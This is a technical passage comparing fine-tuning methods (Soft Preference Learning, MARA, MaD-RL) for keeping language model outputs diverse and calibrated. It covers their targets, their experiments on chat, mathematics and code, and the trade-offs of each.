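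SPL also reduces the effect of the reference model's bias. In the earlier population where 60% prefer answer A, reverse KL with β = 1 gave A 93% of the output when the reference model gave it 90%, and 14% when the reference model gave it 10%. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, SPL's target gives A 65% and 55% in the same two cases. Lowering β to zero would remove the remaining bias and result in preference matching. For the two mathematics solutions, setting α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 reduces the odds from 30 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1.

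### Temperature on tokens and on whole responses

Raising the ordinary reverse KL target to the power β/α gives SPL's target exactly:

[π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)]^(β/α) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α).

The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole responses, whereas the usual sampling temperature flattens the distribution one token at a time. Slocum and colleagues point out that sampling temperature can change which of two responses is more likely, but a temperature on whole responses never does.

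Suppose a model opens its answer in one of two ways. It uses the first opening 55% of the time. That opening leads to good answer 1 in 85% of cases and to each of 15 garbled endings in 1% of cases. The model uses the second opening the other 45% of the time, and it always leads to good answer 2.

| Response | Original | Token-level temperature of 2 | Sequence-level temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
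| Good answer 1 | 46.8% | 20.0% | 27.7% |
| Good answer 2 | 45.0% | 47.5% | 27.2% |
| All 15 garbled answers | 8.3% | 32.5% | 45.1% |

The token-level temperature makes answer 2 more than twice as likely as answer 1, reversing their order. The sequence-level temperature keeps the order but produces more garbled text, because it flattens the distribution over all 17 responses, 15 of which are garbled.

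SPL's text stayed readable at high temperatures, while DPO's did not. Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. Ordinary DPO often reused the doctor's name and the family relationship. DPO at a token temperature of 1.4 varied both but produced many non-words. SPL at α/β = 2 also varied both, with far fewer errors.

The way SPL trains probably explains this better than its target does. It uses a DPO-style loss on preference pairs:

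−log σ( α log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − β log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

The policy starts with a reward gap of zero on every pair in DPO, but with a gap of (α − β) log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)] in SPL. If the preferred response has a log-probability 50 lower than the rejected one, perhaps because it is longer, the gap at α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 is −5 and the loss is large. If it is 50 higher, the gap is +5 and the pair has almost no effect. Training therefore mainly raises the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference model but that people wrote or chose. The exact target would also raise the probability of garbled strings, but these do not appear in the pairs.

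### What Soft Preference Learning achieved

For the chat experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH dialogues with α/β between 1 and 11. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. SPL gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than DPO with a raised token temperature in all nine comparisons. In six of them, it also beat every other sampling method they tried, including min-p, which makes high temperatures safer by discarding any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

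They also trained f-DPO at seven settings from reverse to forward KL, so this is one of the few direct comparisons between changing the divergence and changing the weight on entropy. They describe SPL as competitive with f-DPO or better in all their diversity and quality tests, but they plot the f-DPO results without reporting the numbers. All the runs used β = 0.1, but the same β constrains the policy by different amounts under different divergences.

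A more important missing comparison is between SPL and ordinary DPO with a larger β. SPL with α = 0.2 and DPO with β = 0.2 both raise the raters' shares to the fifth power, so a larger β might provide some of SPL's benefit. Slocum and colleagues kept β fixed in the chat tests, but while preparing their mathematics experiment they found that raising DPO's β from 0.01 to 0.1 substantially improved problem-solving.

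That experiment used a Mistral-7B model, with supervised fine-tuning on chat data followed by DPO or SPL on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The table shows how often at least one attempt was correct. The GSM8K difficulty levels are based on how many attempts another Mistral model needed to solve each problem, and hard problems took more than 64.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
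|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| GSM8K, medium | 128 | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

SPL's best result was on hard GSM8K problems, where its accuracy with 128 attempts was about 10 percentage points higher than DPO's. It matched DPO's 128-attempt accuracy with only 84 attempts. But the gain depends on the setting. At a setting of 1.2, SPL did worse than DPO on the same problems. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling to both methods, DPO did best on hard GSM8K and SPL did best on hard MATH.

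More variety can help a model solve more problems over many attempts, even when it lowers the average success rate. Suppose a model solves one hard problem 4% of the time and another never. Its average success rate is 2%, and in 128 attempts it will almost certainly solve the first problem but not the second. A more varied model that solves each problem 1.5% of the time has a lower average, but it has an 86% chance of solving each one in 128 attempts. Someone who needs a single answer doesn't get this benefit. On easy GSM8K problems, a global temperature of only 1.1 lowered first-attempt accuracy by 10 points.

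SPL also improved calibration. On the multiple-choice tests TruthfulQA and MMLU, the DPO model had a higher ECE than the supervised model it started from. Raising α/β lowered the ECE, which soon fell below the supervised model's, while accuracy stayed about the same. Setting α/β slightly above 1 improved both accuracy and ECE over DPO. These results fit the earlier 70% example, where a temperature of 11 (here α/β = 11) undid the overconfidence of the reverse KL target.

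However, a multiple-choice answer letter is a single token, so sequence-level and token-level temperatures have the same effect on it. Slocum and colleagues accept that ordinary temperature scaling works well in this case. A developer who only needs calibrated multiple-choice answers could therefore apply it to a finished DPO model, or use calibration-aware fine-tuning, without choosing α before training.

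The evidence on opinions is more limited. Slocum and colleagues had models respond 32 times to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o-mini rated each response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. SPL at α/β = 2 gave a wider spread of ratings than DPO. Raising DPO's token temperature to 1.4 gave about the same spread as SPL, but with less coherent answers. The test did not measure whether the answers matched the views of any population. With a neutral reference model, SPL at α/β = 2 would still give a 20% minority only 0.1% of the output.

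### Raising the reward of unlikely good answers

MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation) keeps the KL penalty and changes the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues derive it from the odds between two responses under the reverse KL target. Those odds are even when

R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)].

The less familiar response needs a reward advantage that exactly offsets its lower probability under the reference model. The geometric solution is 30 times less likely than the algebraic one under that model, so it needs an advantage of 0.34 at β = 0.1 and 0.0034 at β = 0.001.

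A developer first chooses a threshold τ for a good response. Among the sampled responses that reach it, MARA takes the one the reference model finds most likely as an anchor, z. Every response y at or above the threshold then receives the reward

R(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)],

and responses below the threshold keep their old reward. Multiplying π_ref(y) by the exponential of the new reward over β gives π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β), which does not depend on y. All good responses therefore have the same probability under the target. In the mathematics example, the two solutions each get half the output once wrong answers disappear.

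The change is equivalent to replacing π_ref(y) with π_ref(z) in the KL penalty for good responses. Among those responses, the penalty acts only as an entropy bonus, while the ordinary penalty still applies to bad responses. Preference matching splits text responses in a similar way, but it uses the reference model's probabilities instead of the reward to decide where the entropy bonus applies.

The reward bonus makes good responses equally likely only under reverse KL. With the same bonus and a forward KL penalty at β = 0.1, the geometric solution would make up 86% of the output and the algebraic one 9%. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a second version that changes the reference probability instead of adding the bonus, and it would make good responses equally likely under either penalty.

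In the earlier test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced each number about half the time and still learned the required format, with either direction of KL.

The results were less clear for open-ended text. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 chat prompts with a learned reward model. They then drew ten responses to each of a separate set of creative prompts and scored them with a different reward model. They added MARA to an ordinary algorithm, RLOO.

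| Method | Reward on new prompts | Variety of wording | Embedding distance | Distinct ideas in ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored highest on reward and variety of wording. But embedding distance fell under every training method, and was lowest under the reverse KL version of MARA. That version's small lead in distinct ideas is within the margin of error of about 0.25 for each figure. The forward KL version's lead is larger and more likely to be real. GX-Chen and colleagues' summary that MARA improves diversity "with no loss in quality, exactly as the theory predicts" is too strong for this experiment.

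In a search for drug-like molecules, MARA found about 4% more high-reward molecules than the standard method on each of two tasks. Structural variety did not improve, and on one task the number of clearly different structures fell from 67 to 59, though this count varied considerably between runs. MARA's advantage also depended on the settings used. At the strictest reward threshold on the second task, MARA found more molecules than the standard method at the setting in the main comparison (1,235 to 1,098), but fewer when each method used its best setting (1,404 to 1,488).

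MARA treats all strings above the threshold alike, so ten rewordings of one story count as ten good responses. There are also far more possible long responses than short ones, so an even spread over all responses would consist mostly of long ones. A more serious risk is that an error in the reward model could lift a rare response above the threshold. MARA would then remove the protection that reverse KL normally gives and make that response as likely as the best one.

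### Training towards a chosen mix

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues at Meta, 2026) lets developers specify the mix of responses they want. The method sorts responses into categories, for example by the language of a solution, and rewards the model for bringing the categories' shares, P, closer to a target, P\*. The divergence measures how far P is from the distribution the model is supposed to reproduce, P\*, so the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" apply to it more directly than to a penalty for drift.

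The reward for a category is the negative of the divergence's derivative with respect to that category's share, plus a constant that makes the reward zero when P equals P\*. The L₂ divergence is half the sum of squared differences between the shares. Forward KL means KL(P\* ‖ P) here, and Jensen-Shannon has its usual definition, which is half the version in the earlier tables.

| Divergence | Reward for category z | Distance from an even mix | Invalid answers |
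|---|---|---|---|
| L₂ | P\*(z) − P(z) | 0.090 | 0.7% |
| Forward KL | P\*(z)/P(z) − 1 | 0.047 | 1.9% |
| Reverse KL | log[P\*(z)/P(z)] | 0.050 | 1.4% |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ log[(P\*(z) + P(z))/(2P(z))] | 0.072 | 0.6% |

The last two columns come from a synthetic task in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had to pick one of five correct options, such as the five oceans. Distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence on new topics, and even a perfect model would score about 0.017 because of sampling noise. Forward KL fitted best in all 16 combinations of prompt type, target mix and distance measure. It gives the strongest reward to a rare category. For a category with a 20% target and a 1% share, forward KL gives a reward of 19, compared with 3.0 for reverse KL, 1.2 for Jensen-Shannon and 0.19 for L₂.

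Forward KL also produced more invalid answers, especially when the prompt did not list the options. Without listed options and with an even target, 18% of its answers were invalid, compared with 11% for Jensen-Shannon.

### Combining a mix with correctness

Kulkarni and colleagues then trained the same model to solve mathematics problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and programming problems in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. The reward was a weighted sum of correctness and the category reward, with 55% to 90% of the weight on correctness. One target was an even mix of the five languages. The other, which they call peaked, excluded English and Chinese for mathematics and Python and C++ for programming, and divided the output equally among the remaining three.

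Reverse KL had the lowest median distance in five of the six combinations of task and target. Forward KL had the lowest in the sixth, where the target was an even mix of programming languages. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a single answer is correct, and the range for MaD-RL covers its four divergences and both targets.

| Task | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, MaD-RL | Distance from peaked target, reverse KL | Distance from peaked target, L₂ |
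|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| CodeContests | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% | 0.006 | 0.095 |

Controlling the mix lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points compared with training on correctness alone. Part of that loss is unavoidable when the target moves answers into languages the model uses less well. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, accuracy ranged from 0.2 points lower to 10.4 points higher, so the models could still learn the task.

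Training on correctness alone turned a nearly even mix of languages into mostly Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests, despite a KL penalty at β = 0.04. The reverse KL target does not require such a large shift. At that β, it removes nearly all wrong answers and weights each language's starting share by how often its answers are right. Hindi answers on GSM8K were right 60.5% of the time at the start. If answers in the other languages were right 85% of the time, the target would reduce Hindi's share from 20% to 15%. Most of the narrowing therefore came from the training process rather than the target, as in the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2.

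Kulkarni and colleagues do not establish why reverse KL overtook forward KL once correctness mattered. Part of the reason may be how reverse KL treats excluded categories, whose target share is zero. For such a category, the L₂ penalty shrinks along with the category's share, while forward KL's penalty stays at 1. Reverse KL's penalty is much larger, and would be infinite if the researchers did not replace the zero with a small number. The larger penalty matters more when optimizing for correctness keeps pushing the model back towards Python.

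For the even target, the limiting factor may be how much extra reward each divergence can give a weak category. At the start, 46.5% of C++ programs and 15.1% of Go programs were correct. Correctness had 90% of the weight, so a C++ program received 0.28 more reward from it on average than a Go program. The middle column shows how much extra reward the other 10% would give a Go program in a group of one Go program and 15 C++ programs.

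| Divergence | Extra reward for Go | Distance from an even mix |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.30 | 0.007 |
| Reverse KL | 0.27 | 0.040 |
| L₂ | 0.09 | 0.062 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.06 | 0.085 |

The divergences with larger rewards kept the mix closer to even, but the ranking changes at other weights. The choice of weight affected the fit about as much as the choice of divergence, so a developer should tune both together.

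### When a category disappears

MaD-RL can reward a category only when the sample contains a response from it. If Go makes up 2% of programs, 72% of groups of 16 will contain no Go programs. If it makes up 0.1%, 98% of groups will contain none. Forward KL's reward is unbounded in theory, but in a group of 16, any category that appears has an estimated share of at least 1/16. The reward for a category with a 20% target therefore can't exceed 2.2.

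If every response in a group belongs to the same category, they all receive the same category reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels this reward, so the update does not push the model towards the missing categories. In some runs, a category included in the target fell below 2% of the output.

Kulkarni and colleagues reduced this risk by fine-tuning the model, with supervision, on correct solutions in all five languages before reinforcement learning. They chose the checkpoint that covered the languages best. The most accurate checkpoint answered everything in the strongest language, so selecting on accuracy would have removed the variety before MaD-RL began.

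MARA has the same weakness. With five responses per prompt, as in its chat experiment, a solution with 1% probability would be missing from 95% of groups. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes the same limit for a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples, and suggests replaying responses from the base model as one alternative. SPL's pairwise loss avoids this problem for responses in the dataset, because it can raise their probability even if the model would never sample them, but it can't directly raise the probability of responses outside the dataset.

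### What each method needs

SPL needs the least new information, since it uses ordinary preference pairs. But like preference matching, it can't separate raters' mistakes from sincere disagreement, and it applies one setting to every prompt, whether the user wants a story or a fact.

MARA needs a reward that reliably separates good responses from bad ones. A program that checks mathematics answers provides one with an obvious threshold. A learned reward for stories gives a continuous score, so the developer has to choose the threshold, and MARA then ignores differences in quality above it.

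MaD-RL needs a list of categories, a reliable way to recognise them and a target share for each. These are easy to supply for programming languages but not for the plots of short stories. Inverse probability scaling, the method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, also needs a way to recognise when two answers are the same, but the rewards determine the mix. Neither method affects variety within a category, so a model could meet its target for Spanish and still give the same Spanish solution every time.

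The 80/20 disagreement shows how much these requirements matter for opinions. With a neutral reference model and accurate preference data, SPL at α = 1 gives the minority its 20%. MARA cannot produce that share at β = 0.1. If the threshold is low enough to include both answers, each gets half the output. If it excludes the minority's answer, that answer almost disappears. MaD-RL can target 20% directly, but only if the developer knows the figure, for example from a survey. Kulkarni and colleagues used one target for all prompts in each run, but public opinion would require a different target for each question.
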